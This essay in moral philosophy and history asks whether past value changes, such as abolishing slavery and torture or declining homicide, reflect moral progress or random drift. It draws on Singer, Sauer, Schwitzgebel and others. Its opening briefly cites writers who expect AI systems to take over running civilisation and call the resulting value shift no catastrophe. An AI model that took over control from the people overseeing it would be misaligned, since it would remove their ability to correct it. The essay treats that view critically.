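# Historical value change: moral progress or arbitrary drift?

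## Values, moral progress and drift: the terms of the question

In 1700 slavery was legal across much of the world, courts in many parts of Europe tortured suspects to obtain confessions, and almost no state gave women a formal say in government. Today nearly every state outlaws slavery and torture, and women vote in almost every country that holds elections. Philosophers, historians and social scientists disagree about why. People may have changed their minds because they saw good reasons to. They may also have changed because they grew richer and safer, because the new values served somebody's interests, or through accident and fashion. Whether a historical change in values was moral progress or arbitrary drift depends on which of these explanations is right for that change.

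The answer bears on a recent dispute about artificial intelligence. Some writers who expect AI systems to take over much of the running of civilisation argue that the resulting change in values will be like those humanity has always undergone, and so no special catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on why values changed in the past. If people gave up slavery in response to reasons, a new change deserves the same trust only if it also involves responding to reasons. If the earlier changes were drift that happened to turn out well, they don't show that the next one will too.

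The idea that history has a moral direction took its modern form in the European Enlightenment of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the French writers Turgot and Condorcet expected scientific discovery and political freedom to strengthen each other over the long run. Kant held only that progress was possible, given reason and decent institutions, while Hegel and Marx described laws of history with a fixed destination. *Moral Progress* (Ruiz de Lira, 2024) recounts how defenders of colonialism then used the idea to justify "civilising" other peoples. After two world wars, the idea looked naive. Philosophers have recently revived it in a more modest form, in which progress may happen in one place and one area of life, and people can lose it.

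### Values, beliefs, behaviour and institutions

A value change is a change in what a society holds to be right, wrong or worth wanting. Factual beliefs, behaviour and institutions can change with or without a change in values. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, similarly divide a society's morality into moral beliefs, the emotions and motives behind action, behaviour, and institutions, and they assume that any progress will show in all four. In practice, one part often changes without the others. Many people in Western countries now think that animals' interests count and find factory farming hard to defend, yet most still eat its products. Child mortality can also fall steeply without any change in moral attitudes. Philosophers sometimes call that sort of improvement "wide" moral progress and reserve "narrow" moral progress for better attitudes (*Vindicating Moral Progress*,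 Blog of the APA, 2021).

A change in factual belief is especially easy to mistake for a change in values, as the end of the European witch trials shows. Lemieux's *Witch-Hunting in Early Modern Europe* puts the number of dead at around 50,000, most of them women. C. S. Lewis argued in *Right and Wrong as a Clue to the Meaning of the Universe* that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, rather than because they had become more humane. He thought that anyone who still believed some of their neighbours had sold themselves to the devil, and were using the powers they got in return to kill people or drive them mad, would still want them punished.

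The last English conviction for witchcraft came in 1712, but Holmes (2014), in *Why did the prosecution of witches cease in England?*, notes that accusations continued throughout the nineteenth century and that scepticism grew more among the elite than among ordinary people. According to an article in Times Higher Education, even the educated sceptics seldom denied outright that witches existed, but they doubted the evidence in particular cases. So the courts changed while many people's beliefs about witches did not, and the judges' doubts could have been factual or moral. A judge who demands better proof may have learned that witnesses are less reliable than he supposed, or he may have come to mind more about hanging an innocent woman.

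Lewis's argument also makes it easy to miss a later change in values. He wrote in a Britain that still hanged murderers, and he expected his readers to agree that if anyone deserved death, real witches would. Many British readers today would say that nobody deserves death. To find out whether values have changed, one has to hold factual beliefs fixed and ask whether people would still judge differently.

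### What makes a change progress

The philosopher Dale Jamieson's "naive conception" is that moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, points out that this definition doesn't require anyone to rank every possible society. One can know that A is better than B, and so that a move from B to A was progress, without knowing how C compares with either. This matters because large social changes tend to mix gains with losses, such as more personal freedom with less community, and there may be no common scale for weighing them.

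Jamieson gives "better" some content by listing things that progress plausibly includes: the abolition of war and slavery, less poverty and class privilege, more liberty, more power for marginalised groups, and respect for animals and nature. He thinks a wide range of ethical theories would endorse the list, but concedes that it is hard to defend against the charge that it is ethnocentric and merely describes the outlook of his own culture.

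A later state can be better than an earlier one by luck, so Musschenga and Meynen count the change as progress only if causal links also join the two states. They imagine an architect who makes random changes to a house plan and happens to improve it. This architect has made no progress in designing the house. They allow for setbacks along the way, provided the end is better than the beginning.

A change for the better is not always moral progress, even when the earlier state led to the later one. In a footnote, Jamieson imagines a world in which everyone stays as happy as before and one additional, slightly happy person comes into existence. The earlier state led to the later one, which contains more happiness, but Jamieson denies that this is enough for moral progress. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) imagines a virus that leaves a whole community unable to digest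 lactose, just as plant milk becomes much easier to buy. The dairy industry collapses and its cows no longer suffer, but nobody notices that the old practice was cruel. Albersmeier accepts that the world has become better but denies that this is moral progress, because the people who brought about the change were unaware that anything moral was at stake.

These cases point to a stricter definition: value change is moral progress only if it is for the better and what makes it better helps explain why it happened. In the dairy case, the new situation is better because the cows no longer suffer, but that doesn't help explain how it came about. Some philosophers prefer a looser definition. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer counts morally desirable social improvements as progress, along with improvements in norms and attitudes, and locates progress in institutions rather than in individual minds. The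 strict definition is more useful for judging the future, though, because an improvement that came about by luck gives no reason to expect another.

### Tracking reasons

The "because" in that definition needs a test. A process tracks reasons if it would have led to different values had the reasons favoured different values. Suppose two countries stop flogging prisoners. In the first, officials examine whether flogging deters crime, find that it does not, and conclude that they can no longer justify the pain. In the second, the government copies a neighbour it admires. Both countries now hold the same value, but only the first reached it by tracking reasons. If flogging had turned out to prevent many murders, the first country might have kept it, while the second would have dropped it anyway.

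The test is hard to apply to the most basic moral claims. We can easily imagine flogging having different effects, but it is much harder to describe a world otherwise like this one in which slavery is right, and so hard to say what abolitionists would have believed there. A workable version of the test varies the facts on which an argument rests or the quality of the argument. We can then ask whether a worse argument for the opposite conclusion would have spread as widely, and whether the better-supported side tends to win across many issues.

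A process can pass this test even if most people in it never reason about the matter. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, distinguish direct from indirect causes of progress. Moral reasoning is a direct cause when it changes the beliefs of enough individuals to shift a whole society, and an indirect cause when it persuades a few people whose view then spreads through prestige, law or conformity. Beliefs about disease spread in the second way. Few people who accept that germs cause illness have examined the evidence, but their belief tracks it, because the scientists they trust would have concluded something else if the experiments had gone differently. A moral view that spreads by imitation may likewise track reasons, depending on why its first adopters took it up and whether anyone could correct them.

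Whether a change in values was contingent is a separate question from whether people were responding to reasons. An outcome is contingent if small differences in earlier events could easily have prevented it. A sound argument may spread only because one pamphleteer survived a fever, but people who accept it are still responding to a reason. A change that was inevitable, perhaps because machines made an old practice unprofitable, may have had nothing to do with reasons.

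It may seem that we must first settle whether there are any moral truths to track. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, and that people can know them. Antirealism, as used here, denies at least one of these. Lewis believed that anyone who talks of moral progress is committed to realism. He argued that one morality can be better than another only if there is a real standard for both to approach, just as one person's idea of New York can be truer than another's only because New York exists apart from both ideas.

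Antirealists have found ways around this. Jesse Prinz takes moral truth to be relative to people's emotional dispositions. According to Albersmeier, Prinz allows that new values may be more consistent, more stable or a better fit with the facts, but doesn't count these as moral gains. Philip Kitcher treats morality as a tool for living together and counts a change as progress when it makes the tool work better. An antirealist of either sort can say that someone who drops a prejudice after learning that it rested on a false belief has reasoned better than someone who drops it to please an employer.

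A realist can say the same, and can also hold that history has mostly missed the truth. Michael Huemer argues that the spread of liberal values is evidence that moral truths exist, whereas Sauer maintains that social change tends towards improvement without relying on such truths. Musschenga and Meynen observe that the debate over realism concerns how to explain moral progress, and doesn't help detect it. Realists and their opponents both still have to examine what happened to find out whether past changes were responses to reasons.

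### Five accounts and what they predict

On one account, values changed because people responded to reasons. They learned facts about those they had excluded, noticed that they were treating like cases differently, or had to answer objections from people they had been able to ignore. Defenders of this account disagree about how early the reasons were available. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, Thomas Nagel thinks ordinary human reasoning was always enough to reveal that slavery was wrong, but people living under feudalism could not have discovered the principles behind free expression and religious freedom.

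Other writers argue that values change with material conditions, because wealth, physical security and technology alter which values people can live by or find useful. Marx held an extreme version, in which a society's productive forces determine the rest of it in the long run. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell hold a milder view, that safety and comfort make it possible for people to extend concern to outsiders but do not determine which new values they adopt.

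Cultural selection occurs when values spread because the groups or people holding them survive, grow or attract more imitators. Sauer believes that this process favours improvement, since the filters through which one generation passes its norms to the next are not morally neutral. That claim needs its own evidence, because a value that makes a group fertile or good at war can spread whatever its merits.

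Drift is value change with no systematic push towards better or better-adapted values. One source of drift is moral fashion, which is value change driven by the status people gain from taking up new moral views early. The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which each step is independent of the earlier steps and has no preferred direction. A character in Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* points out that even a random walk can look like steady progress to someone who measures every past position by its distance from the present one.

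Finally, some people think that modern values are worse than the ones they replaced. Some regret the community and solidarity that gave way to individual freedom. Musschenga and Meynen describe a paper by Markus Christen, Darcia Narvaez and Eveline Gutzwiller that sets out a view with a much older baseline, the generosity and sharing of small hunter-gatherer bands. By that standard, modern violence towards people and destructiveness towards other living things can count as moral decline. Critics who see a decline still have to explain its cause. They may blame wealth or fashion, or say that good reasons once supported the older values and that people have lost sight of them.

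| Account | Direction | Timing | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to reasons | Societies with free inquiry move the same way, even at different levels of wealth | Change follows new arguments, new facts, or a hearing for people who had none | Rare while people still know the reasons; likelier under censorship |
| Material conditions | Values follow wealth and security, up or down | Change follows growth, perhaps a generation later; earlier arguments have little effect | Poverty, war or fear brings older values back |
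| Cultural selection | Towards whatever helps its holders multiply, win or attract imitators | Slow, usually over generations; faster where groups compete closely | Likely when new surroundings reward different values |
| Fashion or drift | None in the long run; societies in contact move together, isolated ones scatter | Irregular; fashions come in bursts that start among people seeking status | Easy, especially once a view no longer sets anyone apart |
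| Decline | Away from older and better values | Begins when whatever upheld the older values weakens | Possible where some community has preserved the older way of life |

Some authors make these predictions themselves. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, whose theory Rehren and Blunden examine, expect reasoned change to last longer than change from random drift or the influence of prestigious people. Ruiz de Lira expects backsliding above all when material conditions worsen or outsiders seem threatening, as the material account would suggest.

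The direction of value change is weak evidence of whether reasons, wealth or selection caused it. Wealth, literacy, trade and public argument grew together in many of the same countries over the last two centuries, so a liberal trend there is roughly what one would expect under any of the three explanations. The timing of a change is better evidence. Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the belief that footbinding was wrong was widespread in China long before the practice ended, and that collective shame and a concern for honour finally moved people to give it up. If Appiah is right, moral argument did not determine when footbinding ended, though it may have determined what people were ashamed of.

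## Why earlier values always look worse from where we stand

To call a change in values an improvement, people need a standard, and the obvious one is the values they already hold. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong will rank a society that has abolished it above one that hasn't. The ranking may well be right. The circularity problem is that people in any period would favour their own values if they judged this way, whatever those values were, so the result is weak evidence about whether values have improved over time.

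*Is Morality Preference?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents the problem as an argument between two invented characters. Subhan thinks morality is nothing more than what people want. Obert disagrees, and cites free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as evidence of three thousand years of moral progress. Subhan replies that even a random walk would look like progress if its earlier steps were compared with the present, and concludes only that Obert hasn't established a direction. He allows that values might still show a consistent trend as people think of more arguments. His point removes one piece of evidence for progress, but it isn't evidence that history was random.

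In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) has a sceptic make a similar point. If you accept the mainstream moral views of your time, the sceptic says, you will, almost by definition, find them closer to correct than earlier views. Someone brought up on the values of Spartan warriors or Virginia's slave plantations would think that modern culture had gone wrong.

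### A random walk that looks like progress

Schwitzgebel asks us to picture a culture's values as 26 numbers, labelled A to Z, each between -1 and +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, while another, which thinks people ought to favour their own race, might put it at -0.3. If values follow a random walk, these numbers shift by chance, and people endorse whatever values they end up with. Schwitzgebel also outlines how historical data might test this idea.

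To calculate how such a history would look, we can assume that in each generation every value moves up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the other values and of its own earlier moves. We can also assume that people think a society is worse the further its values are from their own. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across the 26 values.

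In one generation, the average squared change in each value is 0.01. Because the steps are independent, the squared changes add up, giving 0.01 × t for each value after t generations and 26 × 0.01 × t for all of them together. The typical distance between today's values and those of t generations ago is therefore:

√(26 × 0.01 × t) ≈ 0.51 × √t

This gives average distances of 0.51 for one generation back, 1.02 for four and 1.53 for nine. Someone looking back from today would see values improving from the ninth generation to the fourth, and from the fourth to the last, though nothing in the model makes any set of values better than another. A single random walk would be less smooth than these averages. For example, there is roughly a one in five chance that the tenth generation back would be slightly closer to the present than the ninth. The calculation also ignores the limits at -1 and +1,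 which would shrink the distances somewhat.

The improvement even seems to speed up. The gap takes five generations to shrink from 1.53 to 1.02, three more to reach 0.51, and only one more to close. Sauer observes in *Moral Teleology* that the gains he has in mind, such as the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women, are extremely recent, and that almost nothing of the kind happened for most of human history. The choice of which reforms to list depends on the standards of whoever is choosing, even though the dates of the reforms don't. A list drawn up by present standards would tend to cluster near the present even if values had only drifted.

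People nine generations ago would also find themselves 1.53 away from us, and would see the same history as decline, with each later generation worse than the last. Schwitzgebel mentions the complication that people have always complained that the young fall short of some imagined past. This fits the model if older people judge by the values they formed decades ago, since the young have had time to move away from those values. But in some of these complaints, older people accuse the young of failing to live up to values that both generations hold.

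### Sauer's reply to the charge of circularity

Sauer thinks the worry would also count against progress in science, technology and mathematics, since we judge their present state superior by criteria we hold now. He asks what other criteria we could use. Moral standards would look arbitrary, he says, if a society of chess players woke up one morning as poker players and declared chess inferior. He thinks moral change is more like a society in which some chess players protest and ask for rules closer to those of poker. The society tries a few, finds that they suit more people, and adopts others. Neighbouring backgammon players start copying them. A minority would still like to go back to chess, but the new game developed from the old one through experience.

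The comparison with science is only partly reassuring. A commenter on *Is Morality Preference?* pointed out that newer scientific models make more accurate predictions, but it is not obvious what free speech and democracy increase in the same way. Continuity is not enough for Sauer's argument either, because each stage of a random walk also grows out of the one before. In his story, unlike in a random walk, the players keep the new rules because they suit more people. That explains the direction of the change, but the change is an improvement only if everyone's interests matter, which an aristocrat who did well under the old rules might deny.

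Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, adds that past societies were less united than the sceptic assumes. Many Southerners wanted to abolish slavery, and the slaves certainly didn't think it was fine, although people often say that the American South did. Their objections didn't come from twenty-first-century values, so anyone who sides with them is taking a position that people already held at the time. Sauer goes too far when he suggests that almost always only small elites approved of practices like this, since ordinary Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for generations. Nor does dissent show that the dissenters were right, since some dissenters today want to bring back older values.

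The charge of smugness is easier to answer. Sauer compares judging that another society has worse norms to judging that seven-year-olds read less well than adults, which is true and not disrespectful. He denies that such a judgement justifies invading or coercing that society, or that it makes its members worse people, since they are often trapped by institutions they didn't choose. He adds that if nobody could criticise another culture, non-Western cultures couldn't criticise the West either. Judgements of progress therefore need not be arrogant, but they could still be circular.

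### Looking for a yardstick outside the present

It is hard to settle the matter by defining moral progress. The philosopher Ruth Macklin, whom Sauer discusses, proposed in 1977 that one society has made more moral progress than another if it tolerates less suffering and recognizes human dignity more. Sauer shares both aims, but he doesn't think that someone who rejects them has misunderstood the words "moral progress". *Whither Moral Progress?* raises the same difficulty for the idea that progress means people helping each other more. By that definition, a world in which everyone always helped everyone else would be morally perfect, which one can sensibly doubt.

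**Criteria that both sides accept.** A more modest approach is to judge a change only by values that people held both before and after it. Sauer suspects that the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams is right that moral progress more often involves better understanding the values people already have than discovering new principles. Suppose a navy that has always condemned cruelty comes to see flogging as cruel. The standard has stayed the same, so a drifting standard can't explain why the earlier practice now looks worse. But one still has to assume that the shared value is good and decide how much it should count. A captain in 1800 might have agreed that flogging was cruel but thought discipline more important. This approach also leaves out values the two societies don't share, such as honour or sexual purity, which are often what the dispute is about. If two societies share five of Schwitzgebel's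 26 values, an improvement by those five doesn't show an improvement overall.

**Removing factual errors.** Subhan suspects that most apparent changes in morality are corrections of factual errors. Someone who admires communism may turn against it after learning more about Russian history, while still wanting a higher standard of living, as they did before. The evidence gives the change a direction, and we can call the earlier belief false without appealing to modern values, so this yardstick is the least open to the charge of circularity. But it works only where the old value depended on the error. Obert grants that most societies thousands of years ago held false beliefs about women, but thinks they also cared little about what happened to women. If he is right, correcting those beliefs might not have changed their values.

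**Removing inconsistencies.** Obert also argues that people who think it wrong to enslave their own family and friends can't explain why a difference of colour should make slavery right. Past societies could also recognise that like cases shouldn't be treated differently for no reason. But this demand for consistency doesn't tell people which of their judgements to give up. A commenter on *Whither Moral Progress?* proposed counting circular preferences as a sign of moral error, but admitted that this can reveal a circle without showing where to break it. A slaveholder could become more consistent by freeing his slaves or by becoming willing to enslave his neighbours. People can also care only about their own group without being inconsistent. Sauer argues that they become inconsistent when they say their group matters because its members can reason or suffer, and then find that outsiders can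 do the same. The pressure to include outsiders therefore depends on what people already believe about why anyone matters.

**Solving a problem the earlier society recognised.** Pinkard (2025), in *Forms of Life*, says that the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi accepts Philip Kitcher's distinction between progress away from a bad situation and progress towards a goal. Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, treats progress as solving problems and learning from experience, with no goal fixed in advance. Success is then measured from the starting point, so a society hasn't progressed merely because it has come to resemble ours.

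Solving problems doesn't guarantee moral progress, because people can solve them in pursuit of terrible aims. Sauer's example is the Wannsee Conference of 1942, at which Nazi officials drew on what they had learned to organise the murder of Europe's Jews. He adds that progress doesn't require problem-solving either. In his view, legalising gay marriage required no new ability to solve problems, because it opened an existing institution to people who had been excluded from it.

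Krishnan (2025) raises a related objection by imagining a society that comes to embrace traditional roles for wives through a series of changes its supporters call progress. Progressives might call this brainwashing, but they also want schools to teach some moral views as settled, such as the wrongness of slavery. Krishnan asks why their version should count as learning and the other as manipulation. Jaeggi could reply that a society really learns only if it hears from everyone its arrangements affect, including their victims. That requirement would exclude Wannsee, but it would also introduce the moral claim that the victims' experience counts.

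Sauer proposes comparing two ways of life by which one people prefer once they have tried both. He calls this a Millian test, after John Stuart Mill. He knows of no society that gave up slavery, human sacrifice or witch burning and later wanted it back. If people regularly moved from one value to another and never returned, that would count against a random walk, in which any single value is as likely to move back as to move on.

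Sauer's claim about slavery is too strong. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. Many planters had lived under both systems and wanted slavery back, whereas former slaves in Saint-Domingue fought a war rather than return to it. Both groups had tried both systems, so the result depends on whose preference counts. Sauer compares the reformed society to someone who has taken crystal meth and warns a friend against it. But many people who have lived with and without the drug keep taking it, and we discount their preference because we think addiction has distorted it. The test therefore needs an account of who is a good judge. It also gets harder to apply with time, because about a lifetime after a reform, nobody who lived under the old system is left.

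Someone who expects future people to find moral mistakes in today's values isn't assuming that those values are the best there will ever be. *Whither Moral Progress?* gives the example of chimpanzees, whom a later civilisation might recognise as persons and blame us for mistreating. Yudkowsky concedes that being able to imagine this doesn't prove that progress has occurred. We should also expect future criticism if values follow a random walk, since the next generation's values will typically be 0.51 away from ours and they will think us mistaken.

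Holden Karnofsky writes about how to make ethical choices that will still look good after further moral progress. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he tries to separate the two by counting as progress only those changes that his readers would themselves consider progress, for instance because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He accepts that this won't persuade anyone who regards the growing acceptance of homosexuality as one more random change. On his approach, we have a reason to defer to future people who disagree with us if they have learned something that would change our minds too, for example about chimpanzees, but not if they have only grown up with different values.

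## Widening concern and declining cruelty

If values had only drifted, concern for outsiders should have narrowed about as often as it widened. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that it has mostly widened, and that reasoning is a major cause. He takes the image of the circle from the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, who thought that goodwill begins in the family, spreads to a class and a nation, and eventually reaches animals. The psychologist Steven Pinker has since described a long fall in murder, torture and war that seems to fit Singer's account.

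### From kin to strangers

Singer starts with altruism in animals, meaning behaviour that helps others but leaves the animal itself somewhat worse off. Genes that lead an animal to help its relatives tend to spread, because relatives often carry the same genes. Intelligent animals in stable groups also gain by returning favours and shunning those who don't. Early humans would have inherited both tendencies, but neither leads to much help for strangers.

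Language and reasoning then changed what people could demand of each other. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining itself. But if a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, and lets nobody take hers, the others can ask her what the difference is. "It benefits me" won't satisfy them, so she might say that good warriors deserve a bigger share. Even if she believes this only because she fights well, it commits her to giving as much to anyone who fights equally well, and to taking less herself once her skill declines.

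Singer thinks that custom limited this kind of reasoning in early societies. People argued about what a custom required but seldom about whether to follow it, and a custom could be formally impartial between individuals and still oppress women or the poor. Contact with other societies made customs look optional and helped to produce questioners like Socrates. Singer thinks it was an accident when such people appeared, but not where reasoning leads in the long run. He compares reasoning to an escalator because it is hard to stop partway once you have started. People who admit that "because it's mine" doesn't justify a claim within the tribe will find it hard to explain why "because it's my tribe's" justifies one between tribes.

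Singer gives several historical examples. Plato wanted Greeks at war to stop enslaving other Greeks and destroying their houses, though he allowed them to treat foreigners that way. In 1790 France's revolutionary assembly, appealing to human brotherhood, abolished a law that stopped foreigners inheriting property. Napoleon's legal code soon limited the reform to people whose own countries gave French citizens the same right, and France lifted that limit in 1819. Singer counts the reform as a victory for reasoning over narrower instincts. However, a government that wanted foreigners to invest in France would also have had a good reason to let their heirs inherit.

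### The step that logic doesn't supply

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, sets out the kind of inference Singer has in mind. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. We should respect the interests of people in our tribe.
2. No morally relevant difference separates them from people outside it.
3. So we should respect the interests of people outside our tribe.

The third line follows from the first two, but Michael Huemer objects that the second is not a truth of logic. A villager might think that people who share food in a famine and defend one another owe each other more than they owe strangers. Her view is consistent, and even impartial in one sense, since it lets every tribe favour its own members. Singer notes that moral systems everywhere allow people special obligations to their kin, provided everyone else is allowed the same, so he needs a further argument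 to show that tribes can't favour their members on those terms. One could argue that raiding or enslaving another tribe differs from favouring your own because the victims could hardly be expected to accept it, but this already assumes that their acceptance matters.

Huemer thinks people can grasp the second line by intuition, because it is true. Singer rejected this sort of moral truth in 1981. He found it mysterious how something independent of everyone's desires could give anyone a reason to act. In the preface to the 2011 edition, he wrote that he had become more open to the idea.

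Hopster tries to explain the inference without moral truths. He relies on what the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call consistency reasoning, in which people treat like cases alike or else look for a relevant difference. In Kumar's example, a vegetarian asks a friend who owns a dog how the dog fighting he condemns differs from the factory farming that produces his meat. Hopster admits that such pressure has often made people less inclusive too, since a slaveholder could become consistent by enslaving his neighbours. Consistency reasoning explains why people revise their views once they see two cases as alike, but it doesn't explain why they see them as alike.

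Moral concern may have widened partly because of who takes part in moral argument. Singer points out that the biblical rule against enslaving fellow Israelites permitted foreign slaves, so an Israelite could recommend it as impartial to other Israelites but hardly to Canaanites. He also quotes the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, whose 1944 study of American race relations described how people in open debate appeal to principles about all human beings, because every side already holds those. If Myrdal was right, a more mixed audience favours wider principles without anyone needing special insight into moral truth. Hopster likewise expects values to change when previously excluded people join the discussion. This mechanism can't help those who are unable to join the discussion, such as animals.

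### Disease, conflict and scarcity

Some conservatives who draw on evolutionary theory doubt that concern can widen much further. They argue that humans evolved in competing groups, so natural selection favoured loyalty to insiders and suspicion of everyone else. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell agree that this history makes inclusion difficult but deny that it "hard-wired" people for exclusion.

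Buchanan and Powell compare exclusion to the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it benefits the flea only where predators are common. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders likewise develops when people grow up with signs that outsiders carry disease, compete for scarce resources or threaten violence. Where those signs are weak, a more inclusive morality can develop. They accept that the response may be a matter of degree rather than all or nothing, since people can be inclusive in some ways and exclusive in others.

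Groups that attacked every stranger would also have missed chances to trade over long distances, intermarry and form military alliances, all of which prehistoric groups sometimes did. Buchanan and Powell think natural selection therefore favoured flexibility. Their reply would hold even if it hadn't, because it requires only that people today can respond to strangers with either hostility or openness.

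Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found more ethnocentrism and xenophobia in places with more infectious disease. Racist behaviour also tends to rise in severe economic downturns, and epidemics often bring harsh treatment of immigrants. These correlations don't isolate the effect of any one threat, since places with a lot of disease are often also poor and badly governed.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran a more controlled test, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger rejects the offer. People from societies with developed markets tended to make fairer offers. Fear of rejection could lead even a selfish player to make a fair offer, so this result alone doesn't show that people from these societies cared more about strangers.

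Buchanan and Powell conclude that inclusive morality is a "luxury good", which spreads and lasts only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. Gains can disappear if the threats return, or if people come to believe they have, and leaders sometimes benefit from spreading that belief. The theory does not predict that morality always becomes more inclusive, as the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept the explanation but think it explains only part of the growth of inclusion.

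Huemer considers a similar hypothesis in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, that some genes make people liberal when they are well off and secure. He objects that past aristocrats were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell can answer that security only makes inclusion possible. But the more they rely on this answer, the more they need other causes to explain why people became more inclusive.

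Argument and evidence could be one such cause. Buchanan and Powell mention that British abolitionists arranged speaking tours at which freed slaves refuted the belief that Africans couldn't reason. For anyone who had used that belief to justify slavery, the tours supplied the second line of Singer's inference. On this account, security helps determine whether people listen, and what they hear can then change their minds. The process responds to reasons only in part, though, because a false rumour of disease can stop people from listening as effectively as a real epidemic.

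### Murder and judicial torture

Huemer reports that Europe's homicide rate fell from about 35 killings per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In Western Europe the current rate is closer to 1, according to Human Progress' *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries*. Most of the older figures come from the criminologist Manuel Eisner, who has collected hundreds of local estimates from historians' studies. Human Progress also cites the following estimates from his work.

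| Place and period | Killings per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Florence, 14th century | 150 |
| England, 15th century | about 24 |
| Netherlands, 15th century | 30 to 60 |
| Sweden, mid-15th to mid-17th century | 10 to 60 |

Some historians think these numbers are less reliable than they look. Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hard numbers?* that almost no English records usable for homicide rates survive from between about 1350 and 1559. Elsewhere, the records served different purposes. Some German towns, for example, kept lists of people they had banished, with little detail about the crimes. Amsterdam's later records of dead bodies describe the injuries but not the circumstances, so the historian Pieter Spierenburg had to judge from the wounds which deaths were killings. Estimates of medieval town populations are also unreliable. Eisner accepts in *Long-Term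 Historical Trends* that the figures are imprecise but, as Schwerhoff and colleagues report, replies that systematic error is unlikely to explain a broad pattern found by so many studies.

If the medieval population was twice the estimate, a homicide rate of 35 becomes 17.5. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* lists changes in the treatment of wounds as another source of bias. If modern surgeons could have saved three-quarters of the victims, the comparable medieval rate would fall further, to about 4.4, which is not far above Europe's 3 today. But medieval officials must have missed some killings, and counting those would raise the rate. Killing very probably became rarer, but it is far less certain how much people's willingness to attack each other declined.

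The decline has not been continuous either. Criminal violence rose across the Western world between the early 1960s and the early 1990s (Eisner, 2008, *Modernity Strikes Back?*). Many of these societies were richer than ever at the time, so prosperity doesn't reliably reduce violence.

European courts also gave up torturing suspects for confessions. Prussia abolished the practice in 1754, Austria in 1776 and France in 1780. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that torture frees guilty people who can bear pain and convicts innocent people who can't. His argument may have helped produce the Austrian and French reforms, but Prussia had acted ten years before he wrote, and the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee had attacked the torture of suspected witches as early as 1631.

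The legal historian John Langbein, in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), instead attributes the timing to a change in the law of evidence. Continental courts had needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a capital crime, and they used torture when they had strong suspicions but too few witnesses. From the seventeenth century they could increasingly punish suspects on weaker evidence, by sending them to the galleys or a workhouse instead of executing them, so confessions mattered less. If Langbein is right, this made torture easier to give up, and arguments that had failed for more than a century then met less resistance. His account explains the timing better than Beccaria's book does. The arguments may still have mattered, since rulers could have kept torture in reserve but chose to ban it.

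### Why a long peace is weak evidence

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that people in societies without states were far more likely to die violently than people in the twentieth century, even counting both world wars. Huemer cites estimates that other people cause 10 to 30 per cent of deaths in such societies, based partly on skeletons from sixteen archaeological sites. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson has objected that lists of this kind over-represent unusually violent sites. Pinker's other main claim about war concerns the "Long Peace" since 1945, in which the great powers have not fought another world war.

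A trend in war deaths is hard to find because a few wars cause most of them. The two world wars killed more soldiers than all other wars between states since the early nineteenth century combined, so the average for any period depends largely on whether it includes a war of that size.

Suppose that enormous wars break out at random, at a constant average rate of one a century. The chance of 80 years without one is then e^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent. If the risk had halved in 1945, to one such war every two centuries, the chance would be e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. So halving the risk makes 80 years without such a war only about one and a half times as likely. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely in 1945 should now put the chance that the risk halved at about 60 per cent.

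Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) made the same point with real data. They studied two thousand years of armed conflicts and found no good evidence of a decline. They also argued that past averages probably understate the true danger, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record may not contain one.

Aaron Clauset (2018) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the peace since 1945 would not be unusual if the risk of war had stayed constant, and calculated that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that conflicts between states became less frequent after the Cold War, but found no general decline in how deadly wars are.

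These results don't show that the risk of war has stayed the same, because a test that needs two centuries of peace to detect a change would miss many real changes. Pinker has said that he never claimed the peace was bound to last, and he relies on other evidence, such as the spread of trade and democracy, to explain it. But the Long Peace alone adds little to the case that people have come to value peace more.

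### Better values or better policing?

People may kill less because they expect to be caught, and states may avoid war because their enemies have nuclear weapons. A test of whether values have changed has to hold such risks fixed.

Duelling comes close to such a test. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the sitting US vice-president, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks Hamilton had allegedly made. Duelling was already illegal in both New York, where they lived, and New Jersey, where they fought, but both men were prepared to break the law because their honour seemed to require it. Today a politician who challenged a rival to a duel would look ridiculous, which suggests that values changed as well as policing.

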